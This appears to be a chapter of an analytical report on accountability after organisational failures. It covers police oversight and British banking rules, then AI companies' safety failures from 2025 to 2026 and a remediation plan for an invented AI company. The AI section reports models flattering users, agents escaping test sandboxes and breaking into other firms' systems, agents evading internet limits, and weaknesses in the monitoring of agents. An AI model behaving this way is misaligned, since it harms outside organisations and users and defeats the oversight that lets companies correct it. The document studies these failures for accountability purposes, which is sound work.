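Critics worry that rules like these let real wrongdoers, such as a pilot who flew drunk, escape punishment by filling in a form. The American system deals with this by excluding deliberate violations, crimes and accidents from its protection. Safety specialists call the broader principle a "just culture", in which an organisation punishes recklessness and deliberate harm but not honest mistakes. A bank that followed this principle would punish an adviser who forged a customer's signature, but not one who mistakenly entered the wrong risk rating and reported it.

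Investigators still have to decide whether a case is a mistake or misconduct, often from the account of the person who benefits from calling it a mistake. A company can reduce this problem by promising not to use an adviser's own report against him, while remaining free to act on evidence from customers or its own records.

Even so, the approach suits accidents better than fraud. A pilot gains nothing from a near miss and may die in the next one, so she has good reason to want the cause found, whereas a manager who invents sales benefits from them and doesn't want to tell anyone. Confidential reporting might still help early in a fraud, for example when an accountant has moved one late sale into the wrong quarter and wants a way to undo it.

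### What outside monitoring did to the police

An organisation that can't be trusted to monitor itself may need an outsider to do it. American police forces offer useful evidence because researchers can compare what officers did before and after a federal investigation began. The government has investigated more than 70 forces since 1994 for breaking the law or violating people's rights.

The effects of an investigation depend on how it started, according to Campbell's *What Does Federal Oversight Do to Policing and Public Safety?* (2025), which reviews earlier research by Devi and Fryer. Investigations that followed viral incidents led to less policing and more crime. Other investigations did not change the amount of policing, and crime fell. Public anger may therefore have caused much of the harm, since officers who expect to appear in a viral video have a strong reason to avoid the public.

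Prendergast (2021) studied the Los Angeles police after a scandal in the 1990s. Formal oversight increased in 1998, making the police more accountable to the public, and the number of arrests relative to crimes fell by 40 per cent. It returned to its original level after oversight was reduced in late 2002. There was no similar change at the neighbouring sheriff's department, so a change in the region's crime is an unlikely explanation. Greater oversight may have prevented some bad arrests, but a fall this large suggests that many officers were avoiding trouble, a practice they called "drive and wave".

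Campbell found a more encouraging result in Seattle, where a federal investigation ran from March to December 2011 without much public outrage. Officers made 24 per cent fewer stops on their own initiative. Serious crime showed no detectable change, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 2 or 3 per cent. The officers seem to have chosen fairly well which stops to give up. They cut traffic and suspicious-activity stops, which had made up 55 per cent of the total, by about 40 per cent, and all others by only about 5 per cent. They also wrote arrest reports that were 26 per cent longer, perhaps to protect themselves.

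Fewer pointless stops would be a benefit, especially in the minority neighbourhoods where stops fell most. But Campbell had no data on complaints against officers, so he couldn't test whether misconduct fell. He cites a study by Ba and Rivera that found oversight without public outrage reduced misconduct while leaving crime and the amount of policing unchanged.

Employees may also respond to monitoring by avoiding the work being monitored. If a regulator starts checking every sale of a complicated pension, some advisers will stop selling it, even to customers who need it. Whether this is harmful overall depends on how many of the earlier sales suited the customer. A company or regulator should therefore track the useful work that monitoring might discourage, as well as the violations it targets.

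Monitors also need to be independent of the people they monitor. In many American states, government-licensed private garages test the emissions of their customers' cars. A garage that passes a car that should fail may keep a customer whose repairs are worth far more than the test. Auditors face a similar temptation when the companies they audit choose and pay them.

### Putting a manager's name to each duty

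After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped responsibility by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It concluded that unless an individual is responsible, no one is. To deal with this problem of many hands, Britain introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime for banks in 2016.

The regime assigns responsibility before anything goes wrong. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map of how these fit together. The bank must assign certain duties, such as making sure whistleblowing works, to somebody. Regulators approve people before they take the most senior posts. When the bank breaks a rule, regulators can act against the manager responsible for that area if she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. The bank itself must certify every year that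 less senior staff who could cause significant harm are fit for their jobs.

The regime combines the agency and structural theories. It holds a particular manager to account, as the agency theory would suggest, but the duty belongs to her post and passes to her successor. The regime also gives her a reason to find out about problems, because she may have to explain why she didn't know about them, whereas ignorance could protect a manager under the old arrangements. A manager who has the duty but no power over staff, pay or budgets could still become a scapegoat. The test of reasonable steps offers some protection, because regulators have to consider what she could have done.

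The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) was positive. The PRA, which is part of the Bank of England and helps run the regime, reported that 94 per cent of the senior managers it surveyed had seen behaviour improve, and about 95 per cent of the firms surveyed agreed that the regime had a positive effect. However, it couldn't tell whether the regime had led to more or larger cuts in executives' pay after something went wrong, and firms made only limited use of the procedure for notifying regulators of misconduct.

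The main problem with the survey is that firms were reporting on their own behaviour to their own regulator, and a bank has little to gain from saying that its managers are no more responsible than before. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the survey covered less than 10 per cent of the 1,500 firms that the PRA regulates, but a balanced sample of 140 firms can give a reasonable estimate of what firms think.

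A survey by UK Finance, the banks' trade association, has a similar weakness. According to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*, 60 senior managers at 25 institutions reported a real change in culture and attitudes to risk. But there was less evidence of change among other staff, and junior employees often carry out the misconduct. In *Reforming Bank Culture*, Hickman (2023) concludes that the regime is sound in principle but falls short in practice.

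Enforcement has been rare. Mondaq's *The King's Speech* reported in May 2026 that regulators had not brought a single case under the duty of responsibility. Managers may be taking enough care that no one has needed to punish them, or they may have learned that punishment is unlikely, in which case the duty begins to resemble Tenbrunsel and Messick's weak sanction. The number of cases can't show which explanation is right. Strict enforcement has risks too, because, as *The senior managers and certification regime in financial firms* warns, firms may come to treat a sound culture as a regulatory checklist.

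In Britain, the regime reached banks in March 2016, insurers fully in December 2018 and most other financial firms in December 2019. Researchers could have learned more about its effects by comparing how complaints and fines changed in each group. The comparison would have been imperfect, because insurers had a similar regime in the meantime and complaints about pensions differ greatly from complaints about current accounts.

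### Is structural reform worth the cost?

Structural reforms can be expensive, and critics complain that they take years to work. The British government wants to halve the burden of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which is run by two regulators, the FCA and the PRA. The FCA (2026) announced a first set of simpler rules in April. According to National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026), the two regulators proposed in October to abolish certification. They expect the latest reforms to save firms about £2 billion over ten years, but accept that lighter rules may bring more risk (National Law Review, *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms to Senior Managers*, 2026).

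Without an estimate of how much misconduct the regime prevents, nobody can tell whether that trade-off is worthwhile. Under the proposals, many firms would no longer have to ask previous employers for a regulatory reference before hiring someone for a job that currently needs certification. American advisers who lose their jobs over misconduct often find another in the industry, and references are one of the few protections a new employer has against unknowingly hiring such a person.

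Some structural changes are quick and inexpensive. A company can remove a bonus threshold at the start of the next quarter, or take the power to waive a safety check away from the person who sets the deadline. These changes may reduce sales or delay some products, which is also a sign that, unlike many codes and seminars, they affect real decisions.

Culture is an especially tempting explanation after a scandal, because investigators can call a bank's culture reckless if it lost money on large risks, or complacent if it missed a warning. They rarely visit a similar bank that had no scandal to see whether its staff talk and behave in the same way. Comparing many companies, as Ferraro and colleagues did, avoids only part of this problem. A company can test a cultural explanation better by recording what it expects to find before it looks. For example, if it believes that staff treat safety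 checks as a formality, it should find half-finished checks even in departments that have never had an accident. If those checks are complete, the explanation may describe only what went wrong in one place.

Reorganisation can also be a hasty response, because a board can announce a new committee almost as quickly as it can dismiss someone, and with as little knowledge of the cause. A new unit, such as NASA's headquarters safety office after Challenger, is useful only if it changes a decision. The board could take the last three incidents and ask who would have learned of each problem earlier under the new arrangement, and whether that person could have stopped the work. If nobody would have learned earlier, the company should redesign the committee before announcing it.

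## How have AI companies explained and answered their safety failures?

AI companies have had several serious failures since 2025, and most quickly published explanations. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice blamed a single employee. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta more often blamed a faulty process or a badly configured test. Most remedies have been structural, such as extra reviews, closer monitoring and pauses in training. However, the evidence on whether these remedies worked comes mainly from the companies, and outside evaluators have only begun to check it.

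### When a model misbehaves

An AI agent is a system that can carry out tasks on its own for a long time. A safety failure is an event in which an AI company's system or process causes harm or breaches a safety limit, such as an agent breaking into another firm's computers during a test. Whether any person committed misconduct is a separate question that depends on what people at the company knew and did.

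The same break-in could happen at three different companies. At the first, engineers ran the test in an environment that independent experts had checked, and the agent found a flaw nobody knew about. At the second, an engineer had already seen agents leave the environment, but her manager let the tests continue because a launch depended on them. The third had told customers that staff watched every test, although its managers knew that nobody did. The first company did nothing wrong, the second probably did, and the third would have deceived its customers even if the agent had never escaped.

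A misbehaving model can also be a scapegoat, because a company can withdraw or retrain it much as a bank dismisses an adviser. By the swap test, withdrawing the model achieves little if another model would have done the same in the same test. After its agents broke into another company in July 2026, OpenAI tried roughly the reverse of a swap by keeping the models and changing their setting. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI found the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when unreleased models ran with ChatGPT's ordinary consumer settings. The figure is the company's own, but it suggests that the test conditions mattered a great deal.

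### xAI blames an employee

In February 2025, users discovered that the standing instructions for Grok, xAI's chatbot, told it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had made the change without asking, and that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. The company reversed the change.

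In May, Grok began mentioning claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, bypassing the company's review process. This time the company promised extra checks to stop employees changing the instructions without review. It also published the instructions and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

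Both explanations follow the agency theory. But if one person can change what a chatbot tells millions of people without anyone checking, another careless or partisan employee can do the same. xAI implicitly accepted this in its May remedies, which might have prevented that month's failure if the company had introduced them in February.

xAI's earlier measures did not prevent its next failure, in July, when Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed an update that had been active for about 16 hours and contained old instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The company removed the instructions and reorganised the surrounding system. It did not describe the update as unauthorised, so a rule against unauthorised changes would not have stopped it. Reviewing every change helps only if the reviewers also test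 how the model responds. The failure did not stop the US Department of Defense from announcing a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million two days after the apology.

### OpenAI withdraws a flattering model

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and it became sycophantic, flattering users and encouraging their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It explained that it had started to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and that this had weakened the influences that limited flattery.

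Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the formal tests and a small user trial looked good, and OpenAI went ahead. None of the tests used to approve the launch measured sycophancy. Like the Morton-Thiokol engineers before the Challenger launch, the testers had a worry but no figures to support it.

OpenAI responded by changing its launch review. It said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the figures looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to let some users try new models early. These are structural remedies, because they change what evidence can stop a launch.

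When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5 per cent to less than 6 per cent in tests designed to provoke them. This improvement in the model is encouraging, but it does not show whether the new review works. To judge that, we would need to know how often testers' doubts have delayed a launch since then.

### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

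In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack, the company's agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a very capable, internal-only research model. The models were running with reduced safeguards because OpenAI wanted to measure their full hacking ability and expected the environment to contain them.

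OpenAI also admitted that people had missed chances to prevent the break-in. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's technical report shows that it overlooked or did not act on several warning signs. In late May, an internal team noticed that models under test were reaching the internet, Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. OpenAI wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

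Any connection to the internet was a warning, because the environment was supposed to be isolated and a connection broke a limit that OpenAI had set itself. The first erosion of the space shuttle's O-rings was a similar warning. The connection was a warning even allowing for hindsight, which makes warnings look clearer than they were, especially in hacking tests, where alarming behaviour is what the testers are looking for.

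Testing the structural theory requires knowing what happened after the team noticed. The team may have had no authority to stop the tests, or the people with that authority may never have heard about the problem. Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, reports that leaders who dealt with an earlier outage didn't know what the agents were doing, which would fit Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the company's report contains essentially nothing about its employees' reasoning. Without that, outsiders can't tell whether staff had come to regard escapes as normal, were under pressure to continue or misjudged the danger. The inquiry into the Columbia accident, by contrast, could explain NASA's decisions because it published what managers and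 engineers had said to one another.

OpenAI's remedies were mostly structural. It promised stronger controls on agents, more isolated test environments and more resources for stopping misbehaviour early, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). It also decided to apply its own safety benchmarks to models it does not release. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI ran its automatic review system on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. So OpenAI already had a useful safeguard but had not applied it to these tests.

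In August OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th, and said it would rewrite its safety rules. In September, after another agent got round limits on its internet access, the company said it was pausing other training and tool use for its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. These pauses delay products that the company wants to sell, so they are unlikely to be just for show.

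In October OpenAI reported further weaknesses in how it monitored agents working inside the company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, and his complaint cites more than 80 cases in which the company lost control of agents during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed attacks. As with reports to a company hotline, a larger number may mean more failures or a more thorough search for them.

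### Was it OpenAI's culture?

Bonta called the break-in "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth and rapid development before safety. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

Both statements are structural explanations. Bonta places the cause within OpenAI, whereas OpenAI's reply implies that other companies developing similar technology have the same problem. Failures at OpenAI's competitors give its reply some support but don't excuse OpenAI, because all of the companies may be at fault if they all test dangerous agents without enough protection.

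Bonta's explanation also needs more evidence than the break-in itself, since investigators can almost always blame a company's culture after a scandal. He could strengthen it by showing that managers rewarded staff for speed or overruled requests to stop. The complaint separately alleges human misconduct, claiming that OpenAI assured the public its tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight when they did not. That claim depends on what the company said and knew, rather than on what the agents did. No court had ruled on any of these allegations when the suit was filed.

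### Misconfigured tests at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed at the end of July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April. It said the tests had been misconfigured. The breaches involved three models, one of them for internal use only, so by the swap test a peculiarity of one model is unlikely to have been the cause.

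In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These are also structural remedies. In September Reuters reported that the company had disclosed a fourth incident. The incident may have happened before these changes, so its disclosure doesn't show that the pause failed.

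Meta attributed a 2026 incident in its own testing to a contractor's misconfiguration. This explanation is more specific than Anthropic's because Meta identified who made the mistake, but it could be accurate but incomplete. If a cleaner unplugs a ventilator to use a vacuum cleaner, the cleaner has made a mistake, but the hospital still has to ask why the ventilator was plugged into an ordinary socket and why no alarm sounded. Similarly, a company whose contractor enters the wrong setting should ask who was supposed to check it before the test began.

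### Departures and a merger at OpenAI

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in July 2026, when the company merged its safety and research teams. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the safety teams would answer to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety, and that Saachi Jain would replace Heidecke temporarily. Wired reported the changes on 10 July, the day before the attack on Hugging Face began, so they can't have been a response to the attack.

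OpenAI had already put safety under a research leader once in the previous two years. This arrangement could help safety staff learn about problems during training, when they are easier to fix. It also makes the person who oversees safety responsible for research progress. NASA's safety staff had a similar lack of independence. A useful test would be whether Glaese has stopped research that her teams wanted to continue.

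David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned nearly twelve weeks after the merger became public. He explained why in an October essay for The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he had spent three and a half years at the company, helped to draft its safety framework and overseen the reports for 12 major launches. He wrote that OpenAI was failing to take enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next".

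Robinson mainly objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. This can work when failures are small and reversible, as with the flattering version of GPT-4o. He argued that advanced AI needs safeguards more like those in nuclear power and aviation, where one failure can kill many people. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that he also wanted AI companies to rely more on safety expertise from other fields, and called for new science to ensure that more capable models behave safely when nobody is watching. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary.

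Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), had made a similar complaint when he resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had lost out to new products (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). Fortune later reported that his team never received the 20 per cent of computing power OpenAI had promised, which looks like decoupling.

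Leike and Robinson did different jobs at OpenAI and left more than two years apart, while other people took over much of the safety work. Their similar complaints are some evidence that the problem lay in the organisation. But people who leave in protest are not a representative sample of a company's staff, and those who think safety is improving have less reason to write an essay. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, also resigned, in February 2026. He wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", as quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, but did not give his specific reasons for leaving.

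If the most worried people resign, the remaining staff will be less worried on average, and fewer of them may object to the next risky test. Similarly, advisers who had studied more ethics were more likely to leave firms where misconduct rose sharply.

### Three dismissals, two accounts

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, the week before they published a letter of protest on 8 October 2026. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. The researchers believe OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or working closely with outsiders. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

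Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks and had investigated the break-in. In a post quoted by The Indian Express (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He wrote that talking to METR was his job, and he thought the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. The researchers' letter says he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

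Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had previously needed access to the inbox for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove that access afterwards.

OpenAI's research leaders said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. They denied that the company had ever fired anyone for raising concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI also said that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It gave no further details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

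Outsiders can't tell from these statements which account is right. Both could be partly true, since a company might enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome. The best evidence would be how OpenAI had treated other employees who had mishandled similar information but had not criticised the company. The researchers' account would become much more credible if OpenAI usually gave those employees a warning, and the company's would if it usually dismissed them.

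Colleagues who have seen only the public statements may decide that talking to an evaluator is too dangerous, even if the three did everything OpenAI alleges. A company that dismisses a safety researcher for a genuine offence therefore has a reason to let an independent person examine the evidence and publish a conclusion without the private details.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to scale back its work with METR. Instead, OpenAI signed an agreement in November for further work with METR. But its agreements with outside evaluators limited which OpenAI employees the evaluators could talk to.

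### Safety rules that a company can rewrite

A frontier safety framework resembles a code of ethics because the company writes it, interprets it and can change it. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025. According to TechRider's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*, a Romanian article that draws on Fortune, the company stopped testing models before launch for their power to persuade or manipulate people. It would rely instead on its terms of use and on monitoring after launch. Under the new version, OpenAI might also release a very dangerous model if a competitor had already released a similar one.

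Some experts praised the revision for its clearer risk categories. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, welcomed the effort but objected that the framework no longer required tests of fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose. He accused the company of quietly reducing its safety commitments.

Anthropic rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. In the earlier version, the company pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the new version dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor.

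A serious argument for such a change is that if a careful company stops while its competitors continue, less careful companies may build the most advanced models, and the pause may protect nobody. But the pledge was meant for exactly those times when stopping would put a company at a disadvantage. A company that is level with its competitors has the strongest reason to take risks, and under the new rule it doesn't have to pause. Enron's board used an exception in its code in a comparable way, though secretly enriching an executive is much worse than publicly changing a policy.

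Six months after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training, it paused some training anyway, though much more narrowly than it had originally promised. This suggests that a framework is a poor guide to what a company will do, since the company may do more or less than its framework requires. Companies can also make their frameworks stricter, as OpenAI promised to do after the Hugging Face incident. Readers can tell whether a framework has become stricter or weaker by checking whether the new version forbids anything the old one allowed.

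### What outside evaluators may see

An outside evaluator can check some of what a company reports about itself. In its first statement on the break-in, OpenAI promised a review with external advisers (OpenAI, 2026). It later brought in METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to assess how the agents had behaved. Their report revealed the scale of the attack, though they described their investigation as brief.

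METR and Redwood tested a closer arrangement between 21 July and 11 August, when each sent one researcher to work inside OpenAI. They found several new vulnerabilities in its monitoring system. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

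In September, Anthropic promised to let evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". On 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations, which have different tasks.

| Organisation | Main task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice |
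| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, and test its monitoring |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| Transluce | Judge whether OpenAI's safety tests after training are good enough |

The terms give the four evaluators much less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, though it can ask for others. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

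Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), it agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo can explain publicly how any restrictions affected its conclusions. The arrangement is an improvement on the summer's pilot.

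The rule on conversations is more restrictive. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that it can't publish information from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that she asked her manager to stop a test and he refused. If there is no written record and OpenAI declines to confirm her account, Apollo can report only that the company declined and how this limits its conclusions. The evaluators will therefore probably learn much more about how models behave than about how managers make decisions.

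A study that Transluce plans for 2027 may come closest to filling this gap. It would examine how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release. If OpenAI releases a model that failed a test, evidence about who approved the release, and why, would bear directly on the structural theory.

Independence is another concern, because OpenAI chose all four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for resolving disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest. These could matter for Goodfire in particular. OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, but Goodfire reportedly declined. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks much like a contract to help OpenAI, though he welcomes the help.

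According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presents the agreements as part of its commitments under a voluntary accord it signed at the White House in September. Mowshowitz accepts that they may satisfy the accord, but not that they satisfy Altman's earlier, stronger promise. Outside evaluators have already shown they can be useful at more than one company. METR's November assessment of how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research increased concern about AI systems that help build their successors.

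### Explanations and remedies compared

Companies usually introduce ethics training after a scandal, but none of the remedies described here was ethics training. No company presented replacing a senior leader as its main answer to a safety failure. Most of the remedies were changes to structure, and several were expensive. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each had another failure or disclosure after their first remedies, but this is too little information to estimate how many failures the remedies prevented.

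| Case | Company's explanation | Response | Type | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, February 2025 | A new employee acted without asking | Reversed the change | Correction only | Another unauthorised change in May |
| xAI, May 2025 | Someone got round the review process | Stricter review, published instructions, constant monitoring | Structure | A different failure in July |
| xAI, July 2025 | An update contained old instructions | Removed them and reorganised the system | Structure | A US defence contract within days |
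| OpenAI, April 2025 | Training favoured agreeable answers, and tests missed it | Withdrew the update and changed launch review | Structure | Less sycophancy in OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5 |
| OpenAI, July 2026 break-in | Models escaped a flawed test environment, and staff missed early signs | Better isolation and monitoring, pauses, a promise to revise its rules | Structure and code | More incidents reported, a lawsuit, and limited access for four evaluators |
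| Anthropic, disclosed July 2026 | Misconfigured tests | Halted some tests and paused some training | Structure | A fourth incident disclosed in September |
| OpenAI, July 2026 merger | A reorganisation, not a response to the break-in | New head of research and safety, interim head of safety systems | Leader and structure | Robinson resigned and criticised the culture |
| OpenAI, autumn 2026 dismissals | Three researchers mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute | Dismissed them | Membership | Fear of speaking out, according to the researchers |
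| Anthropic, February 2026 | A planned revision of its policy | Dropped a pledge to pause | Code | A narrower pause in August anyway |

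## What should an AI company do after a safety failure?

After a safety failure, a company has to protect people at risk before it knows the cause, but it can usually wait to choose a permanent remedy. The steps below follow the case of the invented AI company, where the head of product launched a model without its two-week hacking test because a customer wanted it on Monday, and a journalist found out. Nobody has tested the sequence as a whole, but its order helps prevent a hasty fix.

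### Contain the harm and keep the records

The company doesn't yet know whether the model is dangerous, because it hasn't run the test that would show this. It should start the test at once and meanwhile either withdraw the model or restrict it to customers the company can identify. Withdrawal is safer but may break a contract, so the choice depends on how bad the worst plausible result would be. Neither option works if the company has published the model's weights, the files that let anyone run it. Staff should also search the logs for users who have already tried to use the model to attack a network. The head of product should not make these decisions, because she has a reason to find that the launch did no harm.

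On the same day, the company should suspend the automatic deletion of messages and copy the launch approvals and test logs to a place where the people involved can't edit them. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) point out that software tools record every change to the code automatically, while people record decisions about goals and requirements haphazardly. The invented company can probably recover the exact model it launched but may find no record of who agreed to skip the test. Investigators can recover some of the missing information by interviewing people separately within days. To guard against hindsight, they should ask what each person knew before the launch.

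### Would someone else have done the same?

The investigators can now apply the swap test to the company's own history. Suppose the company has launched nine models under three heads of product since adopting its safety framework.

| Head of product | Launches with a customer waiting | Of these, test incomplete | Other launches | Of these, test incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
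| Second | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Current | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All three people launched a model with an incomplete test, and only when a customer was waiting. This suggests that the position they held is a large part of the problem, although nine launches is a very small sample. If the three incomplete tests had been spread at random across the nine launches, there would have been about a 12 per cent chance of all three falling among the five urgent ones.

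The post doesn't explain everything, either. The first two heads each ran the full test once with a customer waiting, and when they cut it short, they still ran half of it. The current head skipped it altogether. She may be more reckless than they were, or she may have further lowered a standard that had already slipped. The board could reasonably change the post and also ask her to account for what she did.

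### Targets, powers and warnings

Next, the investigators work backwards from the decision. They might find that the sales team promised the model for Monday before the evaluators had seen it, that the head of product would have lost part of her bonus for a late launch, and that she alone could waive the test. They should then trace each warning from the person who gave it. Perhaps an evaluator wrote that two weeks of work remained, and the head of product's weekly report to the chief executive described testing as "in progress". The report was accurate, but the chief executive couldn't have learned from it that anything was wrong. The investigators should also find out how often evaluators object, because if they object to every launch, this objection was a weaker warning than it now appears.

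Sometimes people respond to a bad result by changing the test. Kroll and colleagues describe how the risk department of Silicon Valley Bank, an American lender, found in a stress test that rising interest rates could hurt the bank's bond holdings, and then changed core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. An AI company could similarly lower a pass mark after a bad result, so investigators should compare each test with earlier versions.

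### Remedies with an owner and a date

The company can now match each remedy to a cause and decide who must carry it out.

| Cause | Remedy | Owner | Measure | Date of check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person who sets the launch date can waive the test | Only the head of security can waive it, in writing | Chief executive | Urgent launches with a complete test | After three urgent launches |
| The bonus rewards punctual launches | Take the date out of the bonus | Chair of the board's pay committee | Testing time on urgent and other launches | Next bonus round |
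| Objections stop at the head of product | A written answer before launch, copied to a board committee | Head of evaluation | Objections answered, and launches delayed because of them | Every quarter |
| Two evaluators left and nobody replaced them | Fill the posts and protect the team's budget | Head of research | Posts filled, and evaluators leaving | After six months |

Whoever is responsible for fixing a cause needs the power to change it, so the head of evaluation shouldn't be responsible for a bonus scheme she can't change. The idea of written answers comes from *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which proposes that companies document safety objections, reply to them in writing and pass them upwards by a route that avoids the managers under pressure to launch.

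The company should judge the new waiver rule by urgent launches. Before the change, three of five urgent launches had an incomplete test. If that rate continued, three urgent launches in a row would have complete tests only about 6 per cent of the time (0.4³). Across all nine launches, one in three had an incomplete test, so three complete tests in a row would happen about 30 per cent of the time even if nothing had improved. These figures are rough because they come from so few launches. Staff might also switch to easier tests, so an outside evaluator should repeat some of the tests.

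The table has no row for culture, although the staff's habit of calling the test "the paperwork" suggests that culture matters here. Kroll and colleagues, following the sociologist Susan Silbey, warn against treating culture as something a company can install. A culture can make it acceptable for a junior evaluator to object, but whether the objection stops a launch depends on whether the company has agreed beforehand to accept the losses from a delay. Holding back the next urgent launch until the test is finished would therefore probably teach the staff more than a safety campaign.

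Appointing an official sceptic may disappoint for a similar reason. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a devil's advocate had little effect when the others knew the dissent was only a role. The company would do better to find an evaluator who has real doubts, show her the evidence and give her the power to delay a launch.

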